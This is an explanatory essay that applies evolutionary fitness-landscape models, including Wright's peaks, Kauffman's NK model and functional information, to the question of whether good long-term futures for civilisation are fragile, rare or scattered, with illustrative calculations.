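# Rugged landscapes as a model of how fragile, rare and scattered good futures are

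## What it means to treat possible futures as a landscape

In evolutionary biology, a fitness landscape gives every possible genotype a number, its fitness, which measures how well an organism with those genes reproduces. Two genotypes are neighbours if a single mutation turns one into the other. Biologists picture fitness as height in hilly country and evolution as a climb, and they call a landscape rugged when it has many separate peaks. Possible futures of civilisation can be described in the same way. Each future is a combination of features, two futures are neighbours if they differ in only one feature, and the height of a future is its value, or how good it would be.

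Some writers hold that good futures are fragile, so that a small error ruins them. Some hold that they are rare, meaning that few possible futures come close to the best. The best futures may also be scattered, with long stretches of worse futures between them. Each of these claims is a reason to think a very good future is hard to reach. They are easy to confuse in an argument, but one can be true when another is false.

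### Where the claims come from

The best-known statement of fragility is *Value is Fragile* (2009), a blog essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky held that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it derive, reliably and in detail, from human morals and the standards by which people revise them. His main example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values except a dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind might want the feeling of having made a discovery or found a perfect lover, without caring whether either is real. A third might care about everything people care about except conscious experience, and make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky said he did not know whether this last case is possible.

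Yudkowsky wrote, "A single blow and all value shatters," but added that only some blows would do this, though more than one would. On a landscape, this means that the ground drops sharply in some directions and may slope gently in others. He left most of the supporting argument to his earlier posts, so he relies largely on examples here. They make it plausible that one omission can be ruinous when a powerful mind pursues what remains, but they provide no way to estimate how many omissions would be ruinous.

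In all of these examples, an error in the goals makes the resulting future worse. A different test is to take a good future, change one thing about it and ask how much worse it becomes. "Fragility" covers both, and the answers can differ. There is also a separate dispute over which errors should count as small. Yudkowsky thought that good futures need not resemble each other or the present. If things go well, he expected a galactic civilisation of strange beings who trade in unimaginable goods and live lives he could never understand.

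Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a recent paper by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, defends the claim that good futures are rare. It builds on their earlier argument that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the achievable value. They add that a target can be narrow without being unlikely. For example, very few genomes code for working wings, yet flight evolved more than once.

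For the idea that the best possibilities lie scattered, the classic source is about genes.

### Wright's peaks and Fisher's reply

Sewall Wright, an American geneticist, presented the landscape picture at a congress in Ithaca, New York, in 1932. According to Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, Wright drew diagrams because the organiser had feared that biologists would not follow the mathematics. One diagram was a network of gene combinations in which each line stood for the replacement of one gene. Its largest version had 32 combinations, each one step from five others and two steps from ten. Wright estimated that a real species has around 10^1000 combinations, according to Dietrich and Skipper (2015), in *A Shifting Terrain*, and that a faithful picture would need about 9,000 dimensions. He still drew a contour map on a flat page, with hilltops for the combinations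 that work well together.

Wright was certain there would be "an enormous number of widely separated harmonious combinations". This worried him because selection takes a species up the nearest peak and holds it there, even though "innumerable other peaks" may be higher. To reach one of them, the species would have to cross a valley of combinations worse than its current one, and selection works against that. Wright called the search for a mechanism that could get a species across "the problem of evolution".

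Ronald Fisher, the English statistician and geneticist, had already objected to the idea. Wright had described it to him in a letter of February 1931, predicting a "very humpy" surface because mutations that do harm singly may do good together. Fisher replied in May that stable peaks should become fewer as the number of dimensions grows, and that a single peak with ridges running along it was more likely. Krug and Oros (2023) give the reasoning in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes*, which is that most level points on a high-dimensional surface are saddles. On a line, a level point is usually a peak or a low point. With a thousand directions to move in, it is a peak only if the ground falls away in all of them, so a single rising direction is enough to allow further climbing.

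Wright was not persuaded, and appealed to J. B. S. Haldane, who had argued that more than one corner of such a space could be stable. The two views can be partly reconciled, because Fisher's reasoning concerns the proportion of combinations that are peaks and Wright's worry concerns the number of peaks. Each extra gene gives every combination one more neighbour it must beat to be a peak, so the proportion tends to fall. But each extra gene also at least doubles the number of combinations, so the number of peaks can still rise. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017), in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, study a family of random landscapes with interacting genes in which the expected number of peaks grows exponentially with the number of genes. Neither Fisher's reasoning nor Wright's establishes how high the peaks are or how far apart they are.

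The argument continues. *Predicting evolution and visualizing high-dimensional fitness landscapes* (2013) describes a later version of Fisher's view, due to the biologist Sergey Gavrilets, in which ridges of equal fitness connect the peaks once there are enough dimensions. It also notes that in at least one standard model the high peaks cluster instead of spreading evenly through the space, which is a difficulty for that view.

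Pigliucci has a more basic complaint. Genotypes cannot be laid out on a flat page so that each is next to all its neighbours, so the contour lines on Wright's map are not really contour lines. We can avoid this problem by dropping the map and keeping the network. He also doubts that a species stuck on a low peak has a problem, since selection may only weed out what is not good enough to survive. That doubt has some force in biology but much less when applied to the future, because people who care about the future care whether it is excellent or only adequate.

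### Futures, neighbours and values

A landscape of futures needs a set of possible futures, a rule that says which of them are neighbours, and a value for each. Suppose that futures differ in N features and that each feature has two settings, 0 and 1. A future is then a string of N digits, and there are 2^N of them. The distance between two futures x and y is the number of features on which they differ:

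d(x, y) = the number of positions i at which xᵢ ≠ yᵢ

The distance between two futures is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which their strings differ, which biologists also use for genotypes. Two futures are neighbours if the distance between them is 1, so every future has N neighbours. Only its complete opposite lies at the maximum distance, N. The value function F assigns a number to each string. A future x is a peak if F(x) is greater than F(y) for every neighbour y, and the global peak is the peak with the highest value.

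Landscape models are not specific to genes, and Hwang and colleagues mention uses in economics and management science. In *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) distinguish a landscape's topology, meaning the size of the space and how its points connect, from its topography, meaning the heights of those points. How rugged a landscape is depends on both. Two people who agree about the value of every future can therefore still disagree about how many peaks there are, if they disagree about which futures are neighbours.

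### An example with eight futures

Three features are enough to reproduce Wright's worry. In this example, the first digit shows whether states have given up their heavy weapons, the second whether international inspectors can visit any site, and the third whether a joint force defends any state that comes under attack. The values below are invented for illustration, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on what the digits represent.

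| Future | Value | Change 1st feature | Change 2nd feature | Change 3rd feature | Peak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 60 | 40 | 45 | 50 | yes |
| 001 | 50 | 45 | 65 | 60 | no |
| 010 | 45 | 55 | 60 | 65 | no |
| 011 | 65 | 100 | 50 | 45 | no |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 55 | 45 | no |
| 101 | 45 | 50 | 100 | 40 | no |
| 110 | 55 | 45 | 40 | 100 | no |
| 111 | 100 | 65 | 45 | 55 | yes |

The three middle columns give the value after each possible single change. All three values are lower than the future's own value only in the rows for 000 and 111, so the landscape has two peaks, and they are as far apart as two futures can be here.

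A society with none of the three reforms (000) has a value of 60, and adopting all three would raise it to 100. But disarming alone lowers the value to 40, inspections alone to 45 and a joint force alone to 50. If the society tries one reform at a time and keeps only those that help, it will adopt none of them. Krug and Oros draw the same kind of cube for genotypes, with a lower peak two steps away from the higher one.

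How well the example fits the three claims depends on the threshold for calling a future near-best. If a near-best future must exceed 85% of the best achievable value, only 111 qualifies, one future in eight, and any single change to it lowers its value by 35 to 55 points. If the threshold is 50%, four futures qualify. Three of them, 011, 110 and 111, form a connected group, while 000 is isolated, two steps from the nearest of them.

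### Why one claim does not bring the others with it

Eight futures are too few to distinguish the claims clearly, but twenty features give 1,048,576 futures, which is enough. The next three landscapes are also made up for illustration, not published findings, and the threshold for near-best is still 85%.

Suppose first that each feature has one right setting and each right setting adds 5 points, up to 100. A near-best future has at least 18 features right. Only 211 futures do, about one in 5,000, and they all lie within four steps of each other around a single peak. One wrong setting lowers the best future's score by just 5 points, so the rarity of near-best futures does not imply that a slip would be a catastrophe.

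Now let a future be worth 100 if an even number of its features have the setting 1, and nothing otherwise. Half of all futures are perfect, but changing any single feature of a perfect future destroys all its value, so perfect futures are fragile without being rare. Despite this fragility, changing any second feature after the first produces another perfect future.

Good futures can be scattered without being fragile. Suppose a future gets 5 points for each zero or for each one, whichever setting is more common. All zeros and all ones are then both worth 100, and changing one feature of either lowers the value by 5 points. But these two peaks differ on every feature, and any route between them passes through a future with ten of each setting, worth 50. A society near one peak would lose little from small mistakes, but it would lose about half its value on the way to the other. Two groups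 that favour different peaks would gain nothing by compromising on a future halfway between them.

Most real disputes are about mixtures of these cases. An argument for one claim may well be some evidence for another, but only if facts about how value depends on the features connect the two.

### What the model leaves open

Somebody has to judge how good each future is, because the landscape model does not supply those values. Biologists can measure fitness, for instance by growing bacteria and counting them, but people judge futures differently. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus, who used rugged landscapes to think about justice, put such disagreement at the centre of his account.

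The judge must also provide more than a ranking. Hwang and colleagues note that comparisons between neighbours identify every peak on a landscape but cannot determine which is highest. A full ranking can do that, but "85% of the best" is meaningful only if the values have a real zero. Add 900 to every value in the table and the order, the peaks and the gaps all stay the same, but 000 goes from 60% of the best to 96%, and all eight futures become near-best. So any claim that good futures are rare depends on an assumption about what a future of zero value would be like. The values may also change over time. One of Wright's diagrams showed a species following a peak as its environment changed, and a society that changes its institutions may come to want different things.

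It is also unclear what counts as one feature, because the features of a civilisation do not come as separate units the way genes do. We could describe the same eight futures by keeping the first two features and replacing the third with whether the original second and third features have the same setting. Starting from 000, changing the second feature while leaving the new one alone now switches on both inspections and the joint force. That single step leads to the future formerly written 011, which is worth 65, so 000 is no longer a peak. The new description reduces the number of peaks from two to one without making any future better or worse.

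The model also needs a definition of one step. In biology, the mechanism of mutation mostly settles this. Hwang and colleagues explain that when mutations are rare enough, two are unlikely to arrive together, so a population moves by single changes. Krug and Oros add that, because of the genetic code, a single mutation cannot change some protein building blocks into certain others. Societies have no such fixed unit. A treaty can introduce inspections and a joint force on the same day, and if it can also introduce disarmament, the society at 000 gets to 111 without passing through anything worse. Other changes run in only one direction, but Hamming distance counts losing a language and reviving it as one step each.

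## How interactions between features create many peaks

The landscape of eight futures has two peaks only because of the values invented for it. To find out how many peaks to expect in general, biologists generate landscapes at random and control how strongly the features interact. The standard method is the NK model, which the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman developed in the late 1980s with Simon Levin and Edward Weinberger. N is the number of features, and K is the number of other features that affect each feature's contribution.

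### Building a landscape from random contributions

Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, gave every feature its own table of random numbers between 0 and 1. The table has one entry for each joint setting of the feature and the K others that affect it, which makes 2^(K+1) entries. To value a future, we look up each feature's entry and take the average:

F(x) = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

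Here fᵢ is the contribution of feature i, given its own setting and the settings of its K partners. The partners can be the next features in line or features chosen at random. With 20 features, the tables hold 40 numbers if K = 0, 1,280 if K = 5, and almost 21 million if K = 19. Kauffman and Weinberger used random numbers because they thought real interactions were too complicated to specify one by one, and they hoped random ones would have the same statistics.

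If K = 0, each feature has a setting that is better however the others are set. So there is only one peak, and correcting any wrong setting is a step up towards it. A random starting point has about half its features set wrong, so the climb takes about N/2 steps.

When K is 1 or more, changing a feature alters its own contribution and those of the features that depend on it. Its own contribution may rise while the others fall. Altenberg (1997), in *NK Fitness Landscapes*, calls this conflict "frustration", a term from the physics of disordered magnets. The best setting for one feature depends on how the others are set, so the landscape can have more than one peak.

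At the other extreme, where K = N − 1, every contribution depends on every feature. Changing any feature replaces all N contributions with new random numbers, so a future's value is independent of its neighbours' values. This is called the House-of-Cards landscape because pulling out one card brings down the whole house.

### Counting the peaks

The number of peaks on a House-of-Cards landscape follows from a short argument, which Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, set out. Take any future and its N neighbours. Their values are N + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so each of them is equally likely to be the highest. The chance that it is the future we started with, which makes that future a peak, is therefore 1/(N + 1). Multiplying by the number of futures gives the expected number of peaks:

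expected peaks = 2^N / (N + 1)

For 20 features this is 1,048,576 / 21, or about 50,000. The result doesn't depend on which distribution the values come from, as long as ties have zero probability. The number of peaks also varies little between random landscapes. Pahujani and Krug's variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 150 peaks for 20 features.

Even this is well short of the maximum. At most half of all futures can be peaks, because two neighbours cannot both be peaks. The landscape in the previous section that rewarded an even number of 1s reaches this limit. Peaks can be this dense only if some features interact in groups of three or more. According to *Higher order epistasis and fitness peaks* (2017), a landscape of eight futures can have four peaks, but at most three if features interact only in pairs.

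One objection to the count is that many futures differ only in trivial details and have the same value. Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, address the biological version, in which many genotypes produce the same organism. They treat each connected group of equivalent genotypes as a single point. If values are otherwise random, the chance that the group is a peak is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of different outcomes next to it. A large group usually borders more different outcomes than a single genotype does, so it is less likely to be a peak.

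### How high the peaks are

When K is between the extremes, the simplest case to calculate is one in which the features fall into separate groups of K + 1 and interact only within their group. Each group is a small House-of-Cards landscape, and a future is a peak only if every group is at one of its own peaks. The table below is an illustrative calculation for 20 features, with contributions drawn from a normal distribution. It gives height above the average future in standard deviations of a single contribution.

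| K | Expected number of peaks | Average height of a peak | Expected height of the global peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 336 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 809 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 8,666 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| 19 | 49,932 | 0.42 | 1.09 |

Increasing K affects the height of peaks in two opposing ways. A group's value is an average of K + 1 contributions, and averages of more random numbers vary less, which lowers the peaks. But larger groups also have more combinations to choose from, which raises the peaks. At an ordinary peak, each group only has to be better than the K + 1 alternatives one change away, so the lowering effect soon outweighs the raising effect as K grows. At the global peak, each group is the best of all its 2^(K+1) combinations, and the raising effect is stronger at every K.

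In Kauffman's simulations, the average height of the peaks that uphill walks reached rose and then fell in a similar way as K increased, with the highest averages at small values of K above zero. This pattern applies to typical peaks, so it doesn't imply that a moderate amount of interaction gives the best possible society. Skellett, Cairns and colleagues (2005) showed in *Maximally rugged NK landscapes contain the highest peaks* that the expected height of the global peak increases with K and is greatest on the House-of-Cards landscape, even as the average peak gets lower.

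Chen and Tang (2025) proved in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* that if K is a fixed share of N, the height of the global peak approaches √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18 on the table's scale, as N grows. The limit is the same for any fixed share, so the peak with K at a tenth of N approaches the same height as the peak with full interaction. Without interaction, the figure stays at 0.56. In this model, interaction therefore roughly doubles the best future's advantage over the average one, but makes the typical stopping point worse.

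Kauffman called the decline of typical peaks the "complexity catastrophe": when K is at its maximum, the peaks reached by uphill walks fall towards the average height of the whole landscape as N grows. We should be careful about applying this to societies, because Solow, Burnetas and colleagues argued in *Understanding and Attenuating the Complexity Catastrophe in Kauffman's NK Model* (1999) that it comes from the model's mathematical assumptions and is not an inevitable result of evolution. For example, the model averages over the features, so no single feature can count for more than 1/N of the total. A future in which a few features matter enormously would behave differently.

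### The pattern that several peaks require

Every landscape with more than one peak contains reciprocal sign epistasis, a pattern in which each of two mutations determines whether the other helps or harms. Biologists use the term epistasis when the effect of one mutation depends on another, and sign epistasis when that dependence can turn a helpful mutation into a harmful one, or the reverse. In the typical reciprocal case, each mutation does harm alone but helps once the other is present.

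The eight-future example contains this pattern twice. Inspections and a joint force each do harm alone, but together they raise the value from 60 to 65. Disarmament alone gives 40, inspections alone give 45, and the two together give 55. That is still worse than doing nothing, but it is better than either reform alone, so each becomes worthwhile once the other is in place. Disarmament and a joint force do not form such a pair. Without inspections, a joint force does harm before disarmament and good after it, but disarmament does harm with or without a joint force.

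Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022), in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions*, proved that a landscape with n peaks has at least n − 1 cases of reciprocal sign epistasis. The argument for two peaks comes from earlier work. Of all the routes between the peaks, it uses the one whose lowest point is as high as possible. The futures just before and just after that lowest point differ in two features, so there is one other way to get from the first to the second in two steps. The future on that detour must be lower still, or the route could have gone that way and stayed higher. The first and second futures are therefore both better than either of the futures between them, which is reciprocal sign epistasis.

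Reciprocal sign epistasis does not guarantee more than one peak, because a third feature can provide a way round. Suppose that disarmament alone were worth 62 instead of 40, and disarmament with inspections 70 instead of 55. Inspections and a joint force would still do harm separately and good together in a society that had not disarmed. But that society could now disarm first, then add inspections and then the joint force, improving at every step, and 111 would be the only peak. Srivastava and colleagues report that, with enough features, a landscape can have a single peak even when almost every pair of features shows reciprocal sign epistasis in almost every setting. There are known to be at least two peaks if reciprocal sign epistasis occurs somewhere and no pair has sign epistasis in one direction only. But *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) notes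 that no local condition about reciprocal sign epistasis alone can guarantee several peaks.

Someone who points to two institutions that work only as a pair has shown that one route to reform is blocked, but not that society is stuck, because other routes may be open.

The theorem is also too weak to give a useful estimate. A House-of-Cards landscape with 20 features has about 50,000 peaks, which implies at least about 50,000 cases of the pattern. The actual number is more than 16 million, because a third of all the squares formed by two features show it.

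### Strength and spread of interaction

A better predictor than the number of such cases is how well the effect of a change carries over from one setting to the next. Record how much a change to one feature raises or lowers the value, then alter one other feature and record the effect of the same change again. The correlation between the two effects, across the whole landscape, is γ (gamma). It is 1 if features do not interact and 0 on average for House-of-Cards landscapes. Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima*, studied a broad class of random landscapes in which no feature or group of features is special. They found that the expected number of peaks depends only on N and γ:

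expected peaks = 2^N ∫ φ(z) Φ(z√((1 − γ)/(1 + γ)))^N dz

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. At γ = 1 the formula gives one peak, and at γ = 0 it gives the House-of-Cards result. Evaluating it for 20 features gives about 50 peaks at γ = 0.9 and about 6,400 at γ = 0.5. So even if a change keeps most of its effect from one setting to the next, there can be dozens of places to get stuck.

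The number of peaks also depends on how the interactions are spread among the features. Ghafari and colleagues found that sorting them into separate groups, as in the table above, raises the number of peaks slightly. Confining them to a small minority of the features sharply reduces the number. Suppose that five of the 20 features form a House-of-Cards landscape among themselves and the other 15 interact with nothing. Each of the 15 has one right setting, so only the five can create multiple peaks, and we should expect 32/6, or about five. The same average amount of interaction spread evenly over all 20 features would give about a dozen peaks, and the gap widens quickly as features are added.

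### A slope with noise

The NK model has no built-in direction of improvement. The main alternative, the Rough Mount Fuji model, starts with one. It picks a reference future x*, takes away a fixed amount c for every feature on which another future differs from it, and adds an independent random number to each future:

F(x) = −c · d(x, x*) + noise

If c is zero, only the noise remains and the landscape is House-of-Cards. If c is larger than the whole range of the noise, the only peak is x*, as on a smooth mountain. A slope between these extremes can still remove most of the peaks. Suppose there are 20 features and the noise is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 10 points. With no slope, the expected number of peaks is about 50,000. With a slope of 5 points per feature, half the range of the noise, it falls to about 240.

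This may be the better model for someone who thinks that most good things go together and that the exceptions are local accidents. Nunns and Riehl (2025), in *Accessibility of Modified NK Fitness Landscapes*, studied a hybrid that keeps the interacting sets of the NK model but gives each set an ideal configuration, so that departures from it tend to lower the set's contribution. In their simulations, steeper slopes inside the sets generally meant fewer peaks. So even when every feature has many partners, how rugged a landscape is depends on whether the joint effects have any order in them, as well as on K.

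### Wanting a middling amount of something

Several peaks can also arise when features don't interact in the ordinary sense and their contributions simply add up. Suppose a police force adds 3 units to the power of a world government, a power to tax adds 4 and an army adds 6. Suppose also that 7 units is ideal, and that a future is worse the further it is from 7. The best future then has the police and the tax but no army. But a government with only an army has 6 units, and adding or removing any one institution makes the future worse. Abolishing the army leaves 0 units, adding the police makes 9 and adding the tax makes 10. The army-only future is therefore a second peak, three changes away from the best one.

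The quantity here is additive, but its value is not, because whether more power is good depends on how much there is already. Pahujani and Krug give the general rule that the landscape has one peak if more of an additive quantity is always better or always worse, and can have several only if more is better at some levels and worse at others. For example, if 20 features each add one unit and the ideal is 10 units, every future with exactly ten of the features is a peak. There are 184,756 such futures, more than three times the number of peaks on the House-of-Cards landscape.

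All of those peaks are equally good, however, so being stuck on one does no harm. Srivastava and Payne (2022), in *On the incongruence of genotype-phenotype and fitness landscapes*, found a similar pattern more generally. Selection for a low or intermediate amount of a trait tends to make a landscape more rugged, but the extra peaks are usually almost as high as the global one. This is plausible when many small features make up the quantity, because many combinations then come close to the ideal amount. A few large features allow less fine adjustment, so the best peak near a given starting point may be far from the ideal amount.

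Many political values seem to have this shape, such as the balance between central and local power or between security and privacy. If most of the ruggedness of the future comes from values like these, a count of peaks will greatly exaggerate the danger of settling on the wrong one.

### What would set K for the future

Dependence between features is easy to find, but much of it creates no extra peaks. Yudkowsky gives the example of a future without conscious experience. Whether anyone is there to enjoy a discovery affects how much the discovery is worth, and presumably affects the worth of almost everything else, so K is high on any reasonable count. But if value is a product of positive factors, raising one factor always increases value, by an amount that depends on the others, so there is only one peak. An argument that everything good depends on everything else therefore does not show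 that the landscape is rugged.

*Interdependence, Complementarity, and Ruggedness of Performance Landscapes* reports that researchers who study firms disagree about how complementarity, where one choice makes another more valuable, affects the number of peaks. Under the definitions above, complementarity between two choices blocks a path only if it is strong enough to make each choice harmful without the other.

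Such reversals seem most likely among features that protect or undermine one another, as weapons and inspections do, or that compete for the same resource. They seem unlikely between, for example, one region's musical styles and another's tax system. If most features of a civilisation are like the second pair, only a minority interact, and there will be far fewer peaks than we would expect from an average value of K.

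Kauffman and Weinberger estimated K for antibodies from data. Uphill walks get shorter as K increases, and a maturing antibody goes through about six to eight improving mutations before it stops. The model matches that number if K is about 40. The method assumes that the antibody stops because it has reached a peak. A society might stop reforming for other reasons, such as exhaustion or resistance from people who benefit from the status quo, so the number of reforms it makes before stopping is poor evidence about K.

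Estimating γ looks more promising for existing institutions. Researchers could compare the effect of the same reform in countries that differ in one other important respect, and check how often the effect has the same direction. But countries rarely differ in only one respect, and such studies would sample only a tiny region of the landscape, close to existing societies. Ghafari and colleagues similarly warn that the apparent number of peaks in biological data may depend on whether the sampled features interact strongly. We have no such sample for the features of a distant future, so any value for K relies on judgement.

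## Rarity: what share of possible futures is close to the best

Rarity needs its own measure because the number of peaks in a landscape doesn't determine how many futures are nearly as good as the best one. Suppose a House-of-Cards landscape has 20 features, and each future's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. It has about 50,000 peaks, and about 15% of all futures exceed 85% of the best value. If the values came from a distribution with a few very high numbers, the expected number of peaks would be the same, but near-best futures could be extremely rare.

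### Counting in bits

Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, proposed such a measure for systems whose parts can combine in very many ways, such as letters in a message or units in a molecule. They call it functional information:

I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

E is a level of performance at some task, and F(E) is the share of all possible configurations that reach it. Rarity is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the share. A level that every configuration reaches has 0 bits. If futures have N features with two settings each, a level that only one future reaches has N bits, which is the maximum.

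In the eight-future example, one future in eight is near-best at the 85% threshold, a rarity of 3 bits, and half are near-best at the 50% threshold, a rarity of 1 bit. At the 85% threshold, rarity is 12.3 bits in the landscape that adds 5 points for each of 20 right settings and 1 bit in the landscape that rewards an even number of 1s.

Hazen and colleagues illustrate the measure with ten-letter messages that would bring a fire engine to the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN would probably work, and so might some misspellings. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26^10 possible strings would get a rapid response. That is one in 140 billion, or about 37 bits.

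The measure applies only to a stated task, because the same molecule can be exceptional at one reaction and useless at another. For futures, the task is to score well on some value function, so two people with different values can disagree about how rare good futures are even if they agree about which futures are possible.

Hazen and colleagues also count every configuration equally in their examples, so the answer depends on how we list the possibilities. Suppose a good future needs the right form of government, and only one form is right. Half of all futures pass this test if we list two forms, but only a tenth pass if we list ten. Adding features that make no difference to value doesn't change the share, because it multiplies good and bad futures by the same factor.

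### An estimate from the laboratory

Biologists can sometimes measure rarity by making things at random and testing them. In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, Keefe and Szostak (2001) made about 6 trillion proteins, each a random chain of 80 amino acids, and selected the ones that stuck to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They found four ATP-binding proteins, apparently unrelated to each other or to any known biological protein.

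From this they estimated that about one random chain in 10^11 has any given biological activity, a rarity of 36.5 bits, according to Brem (2001) in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*. The raw count of four in 6 trillion would give about 40 bits, so the estimate implies that the experiment missed most of the proteins that worked. Brem adds that the genetic material attached to the early proteins seems to have helped them bind, so even 10^11 chains might not contain one that works alone.

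Working proteins are rare as a share of all possible chains, but there are still very many of them. There are about 10^104 chains of this length, so if one in 10^11 works, about 10^93 do.

The experiment also used a low threshold, since a protein only had to bind ATP well enough to survive the selection. Molecules that meet a higher threshold can be much rarer. Hazen and colleagues report that among RNA molecules that bind GTP, a relative of ATP, a tenfold increase in binding strength requires about ten more bits of information, which makes the molecules about a thousand times rarer.

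The share of futures that count as close to the best need not fall smoothly as the threshold rises. Hazen and colleagues generated 10 million random programs in Avida, a simulated world of self-copying computer programs, and counted how often each one performed a certain logical operation. The share of programs that performed it at least a given number of times dropped abruptly just above 48 and again just above 58. They suggest that there are several kinds of solution, each with its own maximum. If futures are like this, and the most common kind of decent society can reach only 60% of the best value, then raising the threshold from 55% to 65% would make near-best futures look much rarer.

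We cannot run this kind of experiment on futures. *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* notes that even libraries of 10^13 proteins sample the possible sequences extremely sparsely. A sparse sample is enough to estimate a share of one in 10^11 if it is random, but the societies we have observed are not a random sample, because they all come from a single history. Claims about the rarity of good futures therefore rest on arguments about how value works.

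### Value as a product of factors

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from August 2025, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a model in which the value of the far future is the product of many factors, each between 0 and 1. One factor might be how free people are, and another how well society treats digital minds. Because the factors are multiplied rather than added, a very good score on one can't make up for a bad score on another. A factor of 0.01 removes 99% of the value, however good everything else is.

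How rare near-best futures become depends on the number of factors and how they vary. The calculations in the rest of this section are illustrations, not published findings. Suppose that there are n independent factors and that each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The best possible product is 1, and the chance of reaching a level v is:

P(product ≥ v) = 1 − v · Σ (−ln v)^k / k!, summed over k from 0 to n − 1

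The formula follows from taking logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. The negative logarithm of each factor behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens once per unit of time on average, so the sum of n of them behaves like the wait for the nth event. *Product of n independent uniform random variables* (Dettmann and Georgiou, 2009) notes that this sum has a gamma distribution. The product reaches v if the nth event happens by time −ln v. It falls short if fewer than n events have happened by then, and the sum in the formula adds up the chances of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1 events.

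The table shows the chance of reaching half the best value. The last column is for factors that all take the same value.

| Factors | Independent factors | Functional information | Identical factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 bit | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 2.7 bits | 29% |
| 5 | 0.075% | 10.4 bits | 13% |
| 10 | 4 in a billion | 28 bits | 7% |

If value is the product of five independent factors, more than half of all futures are worth less than 1% of the best. If value were the average of the factors, half of all futures would reach at least half the best value. About one future in 500 would reach 85% of the best value under the average, compared with about one in 1.2 million under the product.

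When a future's value is a product of positive factors, near-best futures are rare because so many things have to go right at once. This rarity doesn't require a rugged landscape, since the product has only one peak if each factor can improve on its own.

A critic could accept the multiplication but dispute the strong assumption that each factor is as likely to be near 0 as near 1. Dettmann and Georgiou's theorem also covers factors that vary over a narrower interval. If each of five factors lies between 0.8 and 1, about 86% of futures reach at least half the best value. With ten such factors, only about 3% do. So the argument works only if some factors can go very badly or many go slightly wrong. The number of factors is hard to say, because "freedom" could be one factor or a dozen, and splitting it into a dozen independent factors would make good futures look much rarer.

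### Factors that move together

The result depends even more on the assumption that the factors are independent. If all five factors rise and fall together, the product reaches half the best value 13% of the time, compared with 0.075% when they are independent. With ten factors, the figures are 7% and 4 in a billion. Even a 10% chance that all five factors move together, with a 90% chance that they are independent, raises the chance of reaching half the best value to about 1.4%, which is 18 times higher than if we were certain of independence.

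There is some reason to expect good settings to occur together. A society that reasons carefully about ethics will probably do better than average on many factors at once, and so will one that can correct its mistakes. But this doesn't change the share of possible futures that have those good settings. If each factor depends on its own features, and we count every combination of features once, the factors are independent by construction. The share changes only if a single feature affects several factors.

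Factors can also trade off against each other. Suppose there are two, and one is always 1 minus the other, like two uses of a fixed budget. Their product is then at most 0.25. Since "near-best" means close to the best achievable value, futures are compared with this lower maximum, and 71% reach at least half of it. With two independent factors, only 15% reach half the best value. The trade-off makes near-best futures more common because it rules out futures in which both factors are high, which lowers the best achievable value. Whether this is good news depends on whether we compare futures with what is achievable or with what we can imagine.

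### Stretching the scale of value

A claim of rarity depends on how values are spaced between the worst and best futures, as well as on where the zero of value lies. Suppose we fix the worst future at 0 and the best at 1, then raise every value to the same positive power. This keeps all futures in the same order, so every peak stays where it is, but it changes the share of futures that count as close to the best. The table shows this change for the five-factor product.

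| Value of a future | Share reaching half the best value |
|---|---|
| Product squared | 1 in 32,000 |
| Product | 1 in 1,330 |
| Square root of the product | 1 in 73 |
| Fifth root of the product | 27% |

The four scales put futures in the same order. They differ only in how much better one future is than another, and that is enough to make near-best futures either very rare or quite common. "Only one future in a thousand is better than this one" means the same on all four scales, because it depends only on the order. Functional information is also the same on all four if we set the bar at a particular future, but it changes with the scale if we set the bar at a percentage of the best future's value.

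Hazen and colleagues acknowledge that the scale of performance "may be somewhat arbitrary". For example, a chemist can measure how much a catalyst speeds up a reaction, or how much it lowers the activation energy, which is proportional to the logarithm of the speed-up. Both measures rank catalysts in the same order, but a catalyst with half the largest fall in activation energy may have far less than half the largest speed-up.

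Gambles are the usual way to set a scale for the value of futures. A future is worth a tenth of the best one if it is just as good as a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of nothing of value. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) applies this test to a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people are free and wonderfully happy, war has ended and nature has recovered. The paper reports the intuition that no future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction, would justify giving up this utopia. If that is right, the common-sense utopia has more than a thousandth of the value of the best future.

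Evidence about experience also bears on the scale, but it is mixed. Forethought cites a survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This suggests that the best experiences may be far better than ordinary good ones. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings do the same. Forethought remains agnostic about whether the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than most other likely uses.

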